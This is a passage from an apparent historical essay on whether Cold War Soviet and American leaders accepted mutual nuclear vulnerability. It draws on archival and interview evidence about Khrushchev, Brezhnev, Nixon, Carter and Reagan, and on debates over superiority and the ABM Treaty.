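Within a year, Khrushchev and his colleagues had adopted much of Malenkov's view. Craig and Radchenko trace the change through edits to diplomatic papers. In July 1955, just before a summit in Geneva, a Foreign Ministry draft implied that a nuclear war would devastate the Soviet Union along with other countries. Someone replaced this with a vague phrase about the countries that took part. In December the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, debated a proposed treaty with the United States and rewrote parts of it, but left unchanged a passage expressing much the same idea, that nuclear weapons put the people of all countries in similar danger. Both papers concerned dealings with foreign governments, so neither is purely a record of what the leaders believed.

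Between the two drafts, on 22 November, the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb. The explosion destroyed almost everything within five kilometres and had visible effects 300 to 400 kilometres away, although the designers had reduced its power by at least 500 kilotons. On 13 January 1956 Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, told Iranian visitors that mankind had moved from the bow to gunpowder and then to a weapon that could destroy a whole city. "We'll all die in a few generations," he said. Khrushchev was in the room and did not contradict him.

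A month later, at the Twentieth Party Congress, Khrushchev publicly revised the doctrine. He said war was no longer inevitable because the socialist countries had become strong enough to stop the imperialists from starting one. The choice, he said, was between peaceful coexistence and "the most destructive war in history". Even Molotov had not objected when the Presidium discussed the wording.

Khrushchev's argument was easier for the party to accept than Malenkov's. He held that socialism would still triumph, but by outperforming capitalism in peacetime while Soviet bombs deterred the capitalists from attacking. He recalled in private that after learning what the weapons could do, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons".

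### Threats from a frightened man

Khrushchev then spent six years threatening other countries with nuclear weapons. In January 1956 he asked an Iranian delegation whether their country would enjoy catching several hydrogen bombs. During the Suez crisis that November, his government sent letters to London and Paris that hinted at a missile attack. In 1958 he boasted to the Chinese leader Mao Zedong that three or four missiles would finish off Turkey and ten would be enough for Britain. He also said he held America "by the throat", but the first Soviet intercontinental missiles entered service only around the start of 1960, and there were about a dozen.

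Craig and Radchenko argue that Khrushchev's fear and his bluffing had the same source. He was sure that no sane leader would let a quarrel end in nuclear war, so he thought he could frighten his opponents at little risk and stop in time. The Suez crisis encouraged him because he believed his letters had forced the British and French out, although they had given up for unrelated reasons.

Khrushchev took risks that are hard to reconcile with a settled horror of war. In November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. He put the chance of a general war over the city at about five percent, though he had told his own party that such a catastrophe was unthinkable. But he began to back away almost at once. In January 1959 he sent Anastas Mikoyan, a close colleague, to Washington to explain that the demand was "not an ultimatum", and he let the deadline pass. An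 ally could also draw him into danger. In the summer of 1958 Mao had begun shelling islands held by Taiwan without consulting him, and Khrushchev had felt obliged to threaten the United States on China's behalf. The next year he broke a promise to give China a prototype bomb.

At the end of 1959 Khrushchev came close to restraint. Military planners on his General Staff had told him that it would take 300 intercontinental missiles to destroy the United States completely. He did not think he needed that many, because meeting President Eisenhower had convinced him that Eisenhower would find even one nuclear explosion in one American city unacceptable. He proposed cutting the armed forces by between a million and a million and a half men, whether or not the West did the same. On 1 February 1960 he suggested to the Presidium that the Soviet Union offer to destroy its ballistic missiles, and insisted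 that the offer was sincere.

The plan depended on an agreement with Eisenhower, and it collapsed in May after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Khrushchev threatened to build more missiles. In October 1961 he had a 50-megaton bomb tested, the largest human-made explosion ever, and TIME reported his boast that even bigger ones were ready. After withdrawing his missiles from Cuba in October 1962, he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonin Novotny, that a first strike could no longer knock out an opponent, because a devastating reply was always possible.

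Craig and Radchenko give most weight to this willingness to retreat when war came near, so, as with Bundy's argument about American presidents, no amount of arming and threatening between crises can count against the theory. Their documents establish that Khrushchev privately admitted the danger and, in 1960, was willing to rely on a small deterrent. They show less about whether he would have kept to that policy, because his colleagues removed him in October 1964.

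### What the officers said

For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines tried repeatedly to get into the archives of the Central Committee and the Ministry of Defence for the years after 1960, but failed. Hines, a former US Army officer who had spent about nine years among government analysts in Washington, decided to question former Soviet policymakers while they were still alive. From 1990, he held long conversations in Moscow with retired officers, weapons designers and party officials. The Pentagon sponsored the work, which he carried out with colleagues at BDM, a contractor.

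The interview record covers 22 people from the Soviet side. Among them were:

- Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988.
- General Andriian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret three-volume manual on strategy.
- Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran mathematical models of war in Europe for military intelligence.
- Iurii Mozzhorin, for 30 years the director of the main research institute for missiles.
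- Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the party department that oversaw the defence industry.

Hines asked each interviewee the same questions where he could, and preferred to meet them alone so that they would not repeat one another's answers. Many were hostile at first, and some said nothing useful until he had met them several times over three or four years.

Former Soviet officials' accounts of the war models agree that a nuclear war would have been disastrous for the Soviet Union. In June 1968 Mozzhorin told a meeting that included Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or second. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that modellers studied a war in Central Europe and found that using a fifth of the nuclear weapons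 there would throw millions of tons of toxic material into the air and make military operations impossible. By 1981, according to Danilevich, the General Staff had firmly concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations in Europe. When Fidel Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to consider nuclear strikes on the United States, Soviet experts explained to him what the fallout would do to Cuba, and he dropped the idea.

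Senior commanders suppressed many of these studies. Tsygichko explained that the state needed an official belief in victory for ideological reasons, and called this belief "theoretical". This helps explain the confident Soviet military writings that alarmed some American readers. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who led an outside review of American intelligence on Soviet forces in 1976, concluded that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war and survive. Burr and Savranskaya reply that ideology demanded this view but "no one in the leadership believed it".

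The interviews do not fully support the claim that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability. Danilevich told Hines that both soldiers and politicians understood how catastrophic a nuclear war would be, but he also said in the same conversation that officers had counted up the Soviet advantages in missile size, silo protection and numbers and "thought that we could win a nuclear war". By his account, the General Staff accepted until the early 1980s that the country might survive such a war. People can know that a war would kill tens of millions of their own citizens and still hope to end it better off than the enemy, as the American Net Evaluation staff did until 1962.

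### Brezhnev and the button

Danilevich's best-known story concerns Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev as party leader. In the early 1970s the General Staff held three exercises to examine the results of an American first strike. Brezhnev, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and Grechko attended the last of them, in 1972. Officers presented the output of a computer model in which the United States fired 70 percent of its strategic arsenal. Danilevich remembered these results:

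| Result of the American strike | Figure |
|---|---|
| Soviet citizens killed | 80 million |
| Industrial capacity destroyed | 85 percent |
| Armed forces remaining | One thousandth of their former strength |
| Radiation in the European part of the country | 3,000 roentgens |

A dose of about 500 roentgens is usually fatal. Danilevich added that a Soviet reply would have been even deadlier for the United States.

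The exercise included three real launches of intercontinental missiles with dummy warheads, and the officers gave Brezhnev a button to press. Danilevich was standing beside Grechko, who was next to Brezhnev. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times to confirm that pressing the button would have no real effect. Danilevich said that Brezhnev and Kosygin had been "visibly terrified" by the briefing. From then until 1990, no political leader took part in another exercise with nuclear weapons.

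Danilevich had written the summary of the study himself, but the General Staff never circulated it because his superiors thought it would damage morale. In later studies, the modellers added coefficients that lowered the estimated damage, on the assumption that some warheads would miss or fail to explode and fewer would burst at ground level, where they create the most fallout. Danilevich thought this made nuclear war look more acceptable and sustained some willingness to fight one until the early or mid-1980s.

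Danilevich told the full story in September 1992, twenty years after the event, and Hines cites no second witness to the scene with the button. However, in an interview in December 1990, Danilevich had similarly described Brezhnev trembling in exercises whenever he had to make a nuclear decision. One of the figures cannot be literally true of the whole armed forces, since a thousandth of several million soldiers is only a few thousand. Danilevich may have been thinking of units still able to fight, or he may have misremembered. The other figures are of the same order of magnitude as American estimates of the time. Russian archives could one day confirm the claim that political leaders were absent from later exercises.

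The scene is strong evidence of fear, but not necessarily of acceptance, because a leader who cannot bear to think about nuclear war may hand the subject to his generals. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev did this. He let the defence minister decide what forces the country needed, and the military drew up its scenarios for nuclear war on its own.

### Striking first with little hope

Hines found that Soviet officers, as soldiers, would rather have struck first than second, but doubted that a first strike would save them. American analysts had tended to assign these two attitudes to different kinds of people. The first strike the officers had in mind was usually pre-emptive, launched because the enemy seemed to be preparing its own.

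The preference began with practical problems. In the 1960s Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel their missiles and another two or three to attach the warheads, while an American missile would arrive in about half an hour. From 1964 to 1966 the General Staff tested its silos by burying large charges of ordinary explosive near them to imitate nuclear bursts. Tsygichko said that in some soils a burst a kilometre away could push an entire silo three metres out of the ground. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a specialist in missile testing, later calculated that a full American attack would leave Soviet crews with just two percent of their missiles fit to fire. The Strategic Rocket Forces' own institute put the figure at ten percent.

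Two percent of the land-based launchers that the 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union is 32, and ten percent is 162. By Bundy's standard even 32 hydrogen bombs would be ample to deter an attack, but Soviet officers worried that with so few left, their threat to retaliate was hollow. Memories of the German surprise attack in June 1941 added to this worry. Grechko reportedly said he would not repeat the mistake of 1941 by waiting to be hit on the head.

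Striking first would not have removed the danger either. Mozzhorin's 1968 result applied to a Soviet first strike as well as to retaliation. In the early 1980s Dmitrii Ustinov, who had succeeded Grechko as defence minister, asked for a study of attacking American silos with missiles on a low, fast path. The analysts found that the angle of approach would spoil the missiles' accuracy and advised against planning such a strike. Danilevich thought that a first strike might eliminate 50, 60 or even 80 percent of the enemy's weapons, but that the last tenth would be enough to destroy the Soviet state.

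Brezhnev and his civilian advisers pushed the armed forces towards a strategy of retaliation. At a meeting of the Defence Council in July 1969, Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the country needed an effective second-strike capability to deter an American attack. The council agreed, over Grechko's resistance. Engineers strengthened silos and, by the mid-1970s, cut the time needed to launch a missile from 20 or 30 minutes to about one minute. The shorter launch time also allowed launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The leadership renounced pre-emption around 1980.

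This spending on survivable forces is some of the better evidence that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability, since a government that expects to win by striking first has little reason to pay for silos that can withstand an attack. But Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that the General Staff never truly accepted waiting for the first explosions before launching, and kept planning to launch on warning. Hines thinks commanders would not have ruled out pre-emption in a crisis. Officers also described deterrence in one-sided terms. General Vladimir Dvorkin, of the Rocket Forces' institute, said the aim was "not to allow" the Americans to believe they could attack without suffering a devastating reply. According to Tsygichko, Soviet strategists never examined mutual assured destruction as a condition they ought to accept.

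### Memory, archives and the two Soviet elites

Hines's witnesses sometimes contradict each other about basic facts. Soviet engineers worked on a system called Dead Hand, which would have ordered a retaliatory launch automatically if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leaders were dead. Kataev and General Varfolomei Korobushin said that it went into service. Surikov said that he had helped to design it and that Akhromeev rejected it, and Danilevich agreed that the work had stopped. Because these well-placed men disagree about whether the system went into service, their memories of what other people believed deserve at least as much caution as their memories of the system.

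The interviewees also had reasons to shade their accounts. Officers blamed the defence industry for building too many missiles, and men who had lost their country and their careers may have preferred to remember themselves as prudent. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not fully satisfied with it and was unconvinced by its claims about the industry's power. There was also little time to question the men further, since Akhromeev killed himself in 1991, six months after his second interview, and Danilevich died in June 1995.

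The largest gap in the evidence concerns the party leaders themselves. Most of Hines's witnesses were soldiers, engineers or officials who served the Politburo, as the Presidium was known after 1966, and none had belonged to Brezhnev's inner group. Hines once asked Kataev, who had worked closely with that group for years, what its members would have done if three American nuclear missiles had hit military targets in Siberia and the Far East. The official answer was that the country would respond with everything it had. Kataev struggled for some time to answer, then said, "I just don't know."

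Scholars who rely on different parts of the Soviet elite reach different conclusions. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian who took part in the arms talks of the late 1960s and early 1970s, concluded that Soviet leaders accepted a stable balance based on mutual deterrence. Hines, who relied mainly on the General Staff and the missile industry, concluded that Soviet leaders thought the balance was unstable and wanted superiority to be safe. Hines observes that Garthoff worked mainly from published material and talks with Soviet diplomats. Each may have accurately described the views of his own informants.

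### From Tula to Geneva and Chernobyl

The best-known public statement of the Brezhnev years has the same problem. In Tula in January 1977, Brezhnev dismissed as absurd the claim that the Soviet Union sought military superiority in order to deliver a first strike, and said it wanted only enough strength to deter an attack. This was acknowledgement at the highest level, and in June 1982 he also pledged that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. But a strict reader could take his denial at Tula to cover only superiority sought for a first strike. That reading would fit what officials told Hines, which was that the country did seek superiority during its missile build-up of the 1970s. It would also fit Tsygichko's statement that parity became official doctrine only after 1985. Brezhnev had also suffered a massive stroke a year before the speech, so it may reflect his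 advisers' views more than his own.

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. That November he met President Reagan in Geneva, and they issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither country would seek military superiority. The wording about nuclear war was American, since Reagan had used almost the same words in a speech to Congress in January 1984. Gorbachev's agreement to it was still remarkable, because thirty years earlier the party had humiliated Malenkov for saying that a world war would destroy everyone.

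The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 seems to have made Gorbachev's existing conviction more urgent. It is sometimes credited with changing his mind, but it came five months after Geneva and three months after he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, so it cannot have produced either step. In a televised address on 14 May, he compared the accident with the far greater disasters that the world's nuclear arsenals could cause, and he extended a Soviet halt to nuclear testing. According to Danilevich, the General Staff also began to include the destruction of nuclear and chemical plants in its assessments of a future war, even one fought with conventional weapons, only after Chernobyl.

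Milne notes that the political scientist Matthew Evangelista dates the Soviet recognition of mutual vulnerability only to Gorbachev's time. But archival records from the 1950s show that Voroshilov and Khrushchev had admitted it privately by early 1956. Gorbachev's time is a more plausible date for the belief that the vulnerability was permanent. Danilevich said that in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union had some 12,000 strategic warheads, officers gave up the idea of surviving a nuclear war.

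Gorbachev does not fit the case for acceptance well, because he wanted to end mutual vulnerability by getting rid of the weapons. Danilevich and his colleagues did not believe that this would happen. They looked for a lower number of weapons that would still let each side deter the other, which is closer to accepting the danger as lasting. Danilevich said that the military had strongly opposed the terms of the arms treaties, because the Soviet concessions outweighed the benefits two, three or four times over. "We were forced to sign something that our hearts were against," he told Hines. The officers gave way because they saw that refusing would not solve the main problem.

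## The case that neither side accepted it for good

By the mid-1960s neither superpower could attack the other without risking its own destruction, yet both kept trying to escape that danger. Milne gives these efforts more weight than what presidents and party leaders said in private. She concludes that for most of the Cold War both governments refused to treat mutual vulnerability as permanent, and tried to end it by building more weapons or changing their strategy.

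### Milne's three tests

Milne uses three tests: what a government itself calculated a nuclear war would do, whether its officials thought their forces could limit the damage or leave their country better off than the enemy, and whether they thought the balance could still shift.

The calculations help to date when a durable balance became hard to deny, which Milne puts in the early to mid-1960s. By 1964 the Soviet Union had around 5,000 nuclear weapons and nearly 500 missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, too many for American planners to count on destroying. But she finds that neither government ever reached a "clear or constant consensus" that the balance would last. She also concedes that a single government could show signs of both accepting and rejecting the balance at the same time. President Jimmy Carter's administration approved a plan for fighting a long nuclear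 war, but it also signed an arms treaty and tried to make its new missile mobile, which would have helped the missile survive an attack.

Milne's method makes a finding of rejection somewhat more likely. It counts officials as having rejected mutual vulnerability if they thought all-out war suicidal but a small nuclear exchange bearable, although many people would call such officials realists. Milne also has no chapter on President Johnson, because she sees his policy as a continuation of Kennedy's. She therefore skips most of the years in which McNamara argued for assured destruction.

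### Nixon's limited options

Richard Nixon had promised nuclear superiority in his election campaign, but in April 1969, three months into his presidency, he said the United States would never have it again. Military planners had calculated that in a nuclear war the country would lose at least 40 percent of its population, about 80 million people, whichever side struck first. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told the National Security Council, "We have no damage limiting capability." By Milne's tests, this was close to acceptance.

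Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the president's nuclear war plan was useless because its only option was an attack with at least 2,500 weapons. He told colleagues that nobody would believe the United States had won if it lost 90 million people and the Soviet Union lost 110 million, but that the outcome "might be worth the effort" if the losses were five million and ten million. He wanted strikes small enough for the two sides to stop and negotiate afterwards.

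Other officials doubted that a small nuclear war would stay small. Seymour Weiss of the State Department asked what would happen if Moscow answered each strike with a slightly larger one. The Pentagon doubted that American communications could survive a long exchange. A war could stay limited only if both sides were willing to limit it, and the CIA saw no sign that Soviet planners were interested in limited strikes.

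The idea prevailed after James Schlesinger, who had long favoured selective strikes, became defence secretary in 1973. He announced the new policy at a press conference without Kissinger's approval, which more or less obliged Nixon to sign the order, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, a few days later. Schlesinger told Congress that a Soviet attack on American forces might cause only hundreds of thousands of casualties. After members objected, the Pentagon revised its estimate twice, finally putting it at between 5 and 18 million.

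Schlesinger later said that the order was "designed to blow away the idea of MAD", or mutual assured destruction, so Milne treats it as an official rejection of lasting vulnerability. The documents also support a milder reading. Kissinger started from the premise that nobody could win a full-scale war, and NSDM-242 left the Soviet Union just as able to destroy the United States, relying on Soviet leaders to decide against it. Milne herself describes the policy as an attempt to sidestep a balance that its sponsors expected to last, which does not amount to denying that the balance existed.

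### Carter's directive

Carter took office in 1977 wanting far fewer nuclear weapons, and as president-elect he had suggested a force of 200 submarine-launched missiles. But in July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for forces and communications that could keep operating through a prolonged nuclear war.

PD-59 came mainly from Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and Brzezinski's military aide, William Odom. Milne finds that both believed the United States could manage a nuclear war and prevail in it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, thought such a war could not be won but supported the directive anyway. He had concluded from a Pentagon study that Soviet leaders cared more about their own survival than about their population, so he wanted a plan that threatened the regime. He told Carter that the aim was to make a Soviet victory, "as seen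 through Soviet eyes", as improbable as possible.

Officials who disagreed had little chance to say so. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, called the idea of waging a protracted nuclear war "fallacious, and totally unrealistic". He resigned in April 1980, apparently without knowing that PD-59 existed, and his successor, Edmund Muskie, learned of it only after Carter had signed it. The directive is therefore good evidence of the beliefs of a well-placed minority, but not of the administration as a whole.

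Brown also thought the United States had to plan for a long nuclear war because he judged that Soviet leaders believed they could win one.

### What Soviet missiles could do

Richard Pipes was the best-known proponent of that belief about Soviet leaders. In 1976 he led a panel, known as Team B, that used the same raw intelligence as the government's analysts. In 1977 he argued publicly that Moscow expected to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. American intelligence analysts of the period similarly concluded in their estimates that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win".

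Paul Nitze, another member of the panel, had worked out how such a victory might happen. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out the sequence:

1. Soviet missiles destroy American land-based missiles while killing relatively few civilians.
2. The president can retaliate from submarines and bombers, but only against Soviet cities whose people have already left or taken shelter.
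3. The Soviet Union still has enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.
4. Knowing this, the president surrenders.

Nitze thought a surrender extremely unlikely, but feared that the mere possibility would encourage Soviet leaders to take risks elsewhere. At a meeting with Carter in July 1976, he cited calculations that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. McNamara's standard had required at least 20 percent. Vance and Brown, who were present, objected that this was a worst case that depended on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence.

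The first step of the scenario needed very accurate missiles. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the party adviser whom Hines had interviewed. American analysts estimated that the improved Soviet missiles that entered service from 1979 had a circular error probable (the radius around the target within which half the warheads land) of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet flight tests showed about 400 metres.

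The difference matters because a warhead must explode close to a hardened silo to destroy it. If r is the greatest distance at which the explosion works, then:

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

Suppose that every warhead functions and destroys any silo within 350 metres of where it lands. If half of the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets (a circular error probable, or CEP, of 250 metres), each has a 74 percent chance of destroying its target, and an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos leaves about 66 silos intact. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chance falls to 41 percent, and about 346 silos survive. Using the actual yields, accuracies and numbers of missiles, Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

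Podvig argues that these missiles, which went into hardened silos, resulted from the Soviet choice of a second-strike strategy. Milne argues that they were suited to a first strike and are therefore evidence that Moscow wanted to escape mutual vulnerability. Podvig has the stronger case on what the missiles could do, because he has the Soviet test results, but his evidence about motive is weaker. Better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles, so Soviet designers may have wanted a counterforce weapon and failed to build one in time.

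The size of the Soviet build-up is also a poor guide to what Soviet leaders believed. Milne notes that the Soviet Union deployed 11 types of intercontinental missile in 20 variants, while the United States deployed 4 types in 6 variants. But the Soviet defence industry pressed for orders to keep its design bureaus and factories busy, and missiles ordered for that reason are weak evidence that the Politburo expected to win a war. Neither the missiles nor the official doctrine of victory can prove Pipes's claim.

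### Reagan's way out

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 surrounded by people who accepted the alarming estimates. In October he signed a directive that made the ability to "prevail" in a nuclear war an official objective. His administration planned for American forces to be able to destroy 3,300 hardened Soviet targets in 1989, up from 1,200 in 1983. It also revived civil defence, because Pentagon models suggested that evacuation and shelters could cut American casualties from 80 million to 40 million. T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, said that "everybody is going to make it" if there were enough shovels to go around.

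Milne thinks the Reagan administration rejected mutual vulnerability more thoroughly than any other, and its position counts as a rejection under both her tests and a stricter definition. Kissinger had hoped to keep a war small, but Reagan's officials thought the right spending could make even a large one tolerable.

Reagan signed the 1981 directive before receiving a full briefing on the war plans, so its language may reflect his staff's views more than his own. During his first years in office he twice asked his advisers how to abolish nuclear weapons. In March 1983 he announced his own project, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would lead to a shield against a full-scale missile attack. SDI makes sense only if vulnerability can end.

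Many people around him thought it could not. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1982, warned that preparing for a long nuclear war meant throwing money into a "bottomless pit". The Joint Chiefs had previously argued for decades that such a war was winnable. In September 1985 the secretary of state, George Shultz, told Reagan that nobody could deploy SDI before he left office. Congress moved money towards more modest defences, such as protecting missile silos.

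Reagan continued to believe in a missile shield. Milne finds that American interest in winning a nuclear war faded at the end of the 1980s mainly because the Soviet Union was collapsing, and much less because officials had concluded that winning was impossible. If so, the United States never fully accepted that a nuclear war could not be won, even though the treaties seem to reflect that belief.

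### Seeking an advantage at the negotiating table

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) produced deep cuts in both arsenals and a treaty that named "strategic stability" as a shared goal, so they seem to be evidence against this conclusion. But Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that Washington used the phrase to win an advantage.

The idea came from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 recommended arms control that would make striking first less attractive. They argued that both sides should favour weapons that could survive an attack, and limit those that could destroy the other's forces or block its retaliation. But the two arsenals differed too much for any limit to affect them equally. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, and 20 percent on submarines.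 The United States had 24 percent on land and 50 percent at sea, where they were much harder to find.

American negotiators described heavy Soviet land-based missiles as the main threat to stability and sought to cut them. They said much less about their own increasingly accurate missiles, which threatened the silos Moscow depended on. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on advanced offensive weapons and on missile defence, so that their country could still retaliate after an American first strike. According to Cameron, the 1991 treaty came much closer to the American position.

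If Cameron is right, the phrase "neither side" fits the 1970s better than the end of the Cold War. By the 1980s Moscow was defending mutual vulnerability and Washington was trying to weaken it. This fits Milne's finding that Soviet leaders had resigned themselves to mutual vulnerability by the early 1980s. They also had an interest in accepting it, because a government falling behind in technology gains from a rule that both sides must remain exposed.

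Brendan Green and Austin Long offer a reason the competition lasted so long. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) summarises their view that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than most people assume, and that competing in counterforce can therefore be rational. Soviet fears fit this view well. Kataev recalled a belief that better accuracy had roughly tripled the effective power of the American arsenal, and Soviet command networks remained a weak point. In the 1980s the Soviet Union responded by putting more of its missiles on road vehicles and trains.

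Keir Lieber and Daryl Press take a similar view. In 2006 they argued that the United States had gained, or would soon gain, the ability to disarm Russia or China with a first strike. Critics replied that their argument assumed complete surprise, and that in a real crisis either country would disperse its forces. Preble and Ruiz report that by 2020 Lieber and Press were arguing more generally that nuclear competition is rational and that the United States benefits from keeping its advantages.

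These arguments can explain why the competition continued even if nobody believed in victory. A state that wants only to be able to retaliate must still harden its silos, move its missiles and replace old radars whenever its rival improves its forces. This spending preserves mutual vulnerability, while spending on accurate warheads or missile defence may threaten it. Some weapons did both, such as the MX, a new and very accurate American missile. Brown defended it as stabilising because it would be hard to destroy, but it could also destroy Soviet silos.

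### Did superiority help?

The political scientist Robert Jervis had an answer to much of this history before most of the documents were open. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) he criticised American policy as contradictory and dangerously destabilising. He could therefore grant that officials had sought an advantage for decades and reply that they were wrong to, because superiority was useless once both sides could retaliate. That reply defends the theory, but it does not show that leaders accepted it. If American strategy was illogical in the way Jervis described, many of the people who made it had not accepted their situation.

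Matthew Kroenig defends the strategy as well as the history. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), whose title reverses that of Jervis's book, he argues that the side with the stronger arsenal expects to suffer less in a war. It can therefore run a higher risk of war during a crisis, and its opponent is more likely to back down. He supports this with a mathematical model and a statistical comparison of past nuclear crises, in which he finds that superiority helps a state prevail.

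Preble and Ruiz, writing for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reject both the argument and the method. They examine four crises: Cuba in 1962, the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. They conclude that the leaders involved found superiority at best irrelevant and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

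Preble and Ruiz's clearest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the crisis, Kennedy discussed whether an air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles on the island before anyone launched them. "What difference does it make?" he asked. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone, which he took to number about two dozen, would have been "a substantial deterrent to me". Preble and Ruiz add that because Kennedy kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, a compromise looked like a victory for the stronger side. Even Vice President Johnson did not know about the promise, and as president he conducted foreign policy in the belief that firmness alone had worked.

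This secrecy is a serious problem for any statistical study, because researchers must first decide who won. Preble and Ruiz also point to a weakness in the theory. If the stronger arsenal decides the outcome and both sides know which arsenal is stronger, the weaker side should give way before a crisis begins. They also cite Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 16 percent of their attempts to coerce states without them, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent of their attempts. But nuclear powers may make harder demands, which would make the two rates difficult to compare.

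The evidence from Cuba does not settle the dispute, because Kroenig's theory also concerns the weaker side, and Nitze may have been right that the American lead helped make Khrushchev back down. Preble and Ruiz concede that superiority could frighten an adversary but deny that it could compel one. The two effects are hard to separate statistically, because there have been few nuclear crises and each had other causes.

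However, the disagreement about Khrushchev has little bearing on whether the two sides accepted the shared danger. Bundy, Preble and Ruiz all describe leaders in a crisis, while Milne describes what governments planned and bought between crises.

### The levels that survive

The criticism does little to weaken the case that both sides privately recognized the danger. Milne accepts that American officials had largely ruled out all-out war as too destructive. She also reports that Viktor Kulikov, chief of the Soviet General Staff in the 1970s, understood that one devastating war study was correct but refused to accept it. Kulikov must therefore have grasped the danger.

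The rival states also still acknowledge the danger, but this is weaker evidence of lasting acceptance than it seems. In January 1984, Reagan said that a nuclear war could not be won, ten months after he announced a programme that he hoped would make missiles useless.

Both governments showed some restraint by keeping to limits on launchers and missile defences, but they competed in whatever the agreements left out. Cameron's account suggests that even the 1991 cuts served one side's search for an advantage.

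The case is strongest against the claim that both governments came to believe their vulnerability would last. Packard held that belief in 1969, as did Vance under Carter and much of the Soviet leadership by the early 1980s. It never became the settled view of the American government. The American officials who shared it were often senior and sometimes numerous, but other people wrote the nuclear strategy in 1974, 1980 and 1981.

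## What changed their minds, tested on the missile defence treaty

In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, turned down an American proposal to limit missile defences. In May 1972 Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which let each country defend no more than two sites. The reversal is a good test of what changes leaders' minds, because a government that limits its missile defences agrees to stay exposed to attack. The two decisions were also only five years apart, which is short enough to compare what had changed with what had stayed the same.

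### Learning, arsenals or politics

Some scholars think that experience, analysis or persuasion changed leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons, a process called nuclear learning. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. Emanuel Adler (1992) gave most credit to American strategists, who worked out the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government and passed the theory on to Soviet colleagues. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasised the role of scientists and doctors who met across the Iron Curtain. If these scholars are right, Soviet leaders should have given new reasons for their policy after such contacts and been willing to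 give up a defence that they expected to work.

Robert Jervis and Steve Weber explained the change mainly by the weapons themselves. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis restated his claim that secure retaliatory forces had made superiority useless, whatever leaders believed. Weber (1990) argued that the huge forces of the 1960s changed international politics and led to the détente of the 1970s. On this account, both governments should have moved towards restraint once their forces could survive an attack, and maintained it for as long as they had those forces.

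Other historians, including James Cameron in *The Double Game* (2018) and John Maurer in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), explain the treaty by money and domestic politics. They describe American leaders who limited their weapons because voters and Congress would not pay for more. If this explanation is right, we would expect those leaders to have doubted the treaty in private, insisted on ways out of it and put their effort into weapons it did not limit.

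Versions of the learning account differ on when Soviet thinking changed and how much had changed by 1972. Milne notes that Adler thinks both superpowers came to see their vulnerability as permanent, and that this led to the first serious arms talks. Evangelista dates the Soviet change to Gorbachev's time in power. He can still hold that scientists influenced policy in 1972, but only by teaching Brezhnev's government a lesson about one weapon.

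### Glassboro

Johnson's advisers were divided over missile defence before he raised it with Kosygin. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), it was one of five major issues in the defence budget that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had not settled by 6 December. McNamara thought Moscow would answer an American defence by building more missiles.

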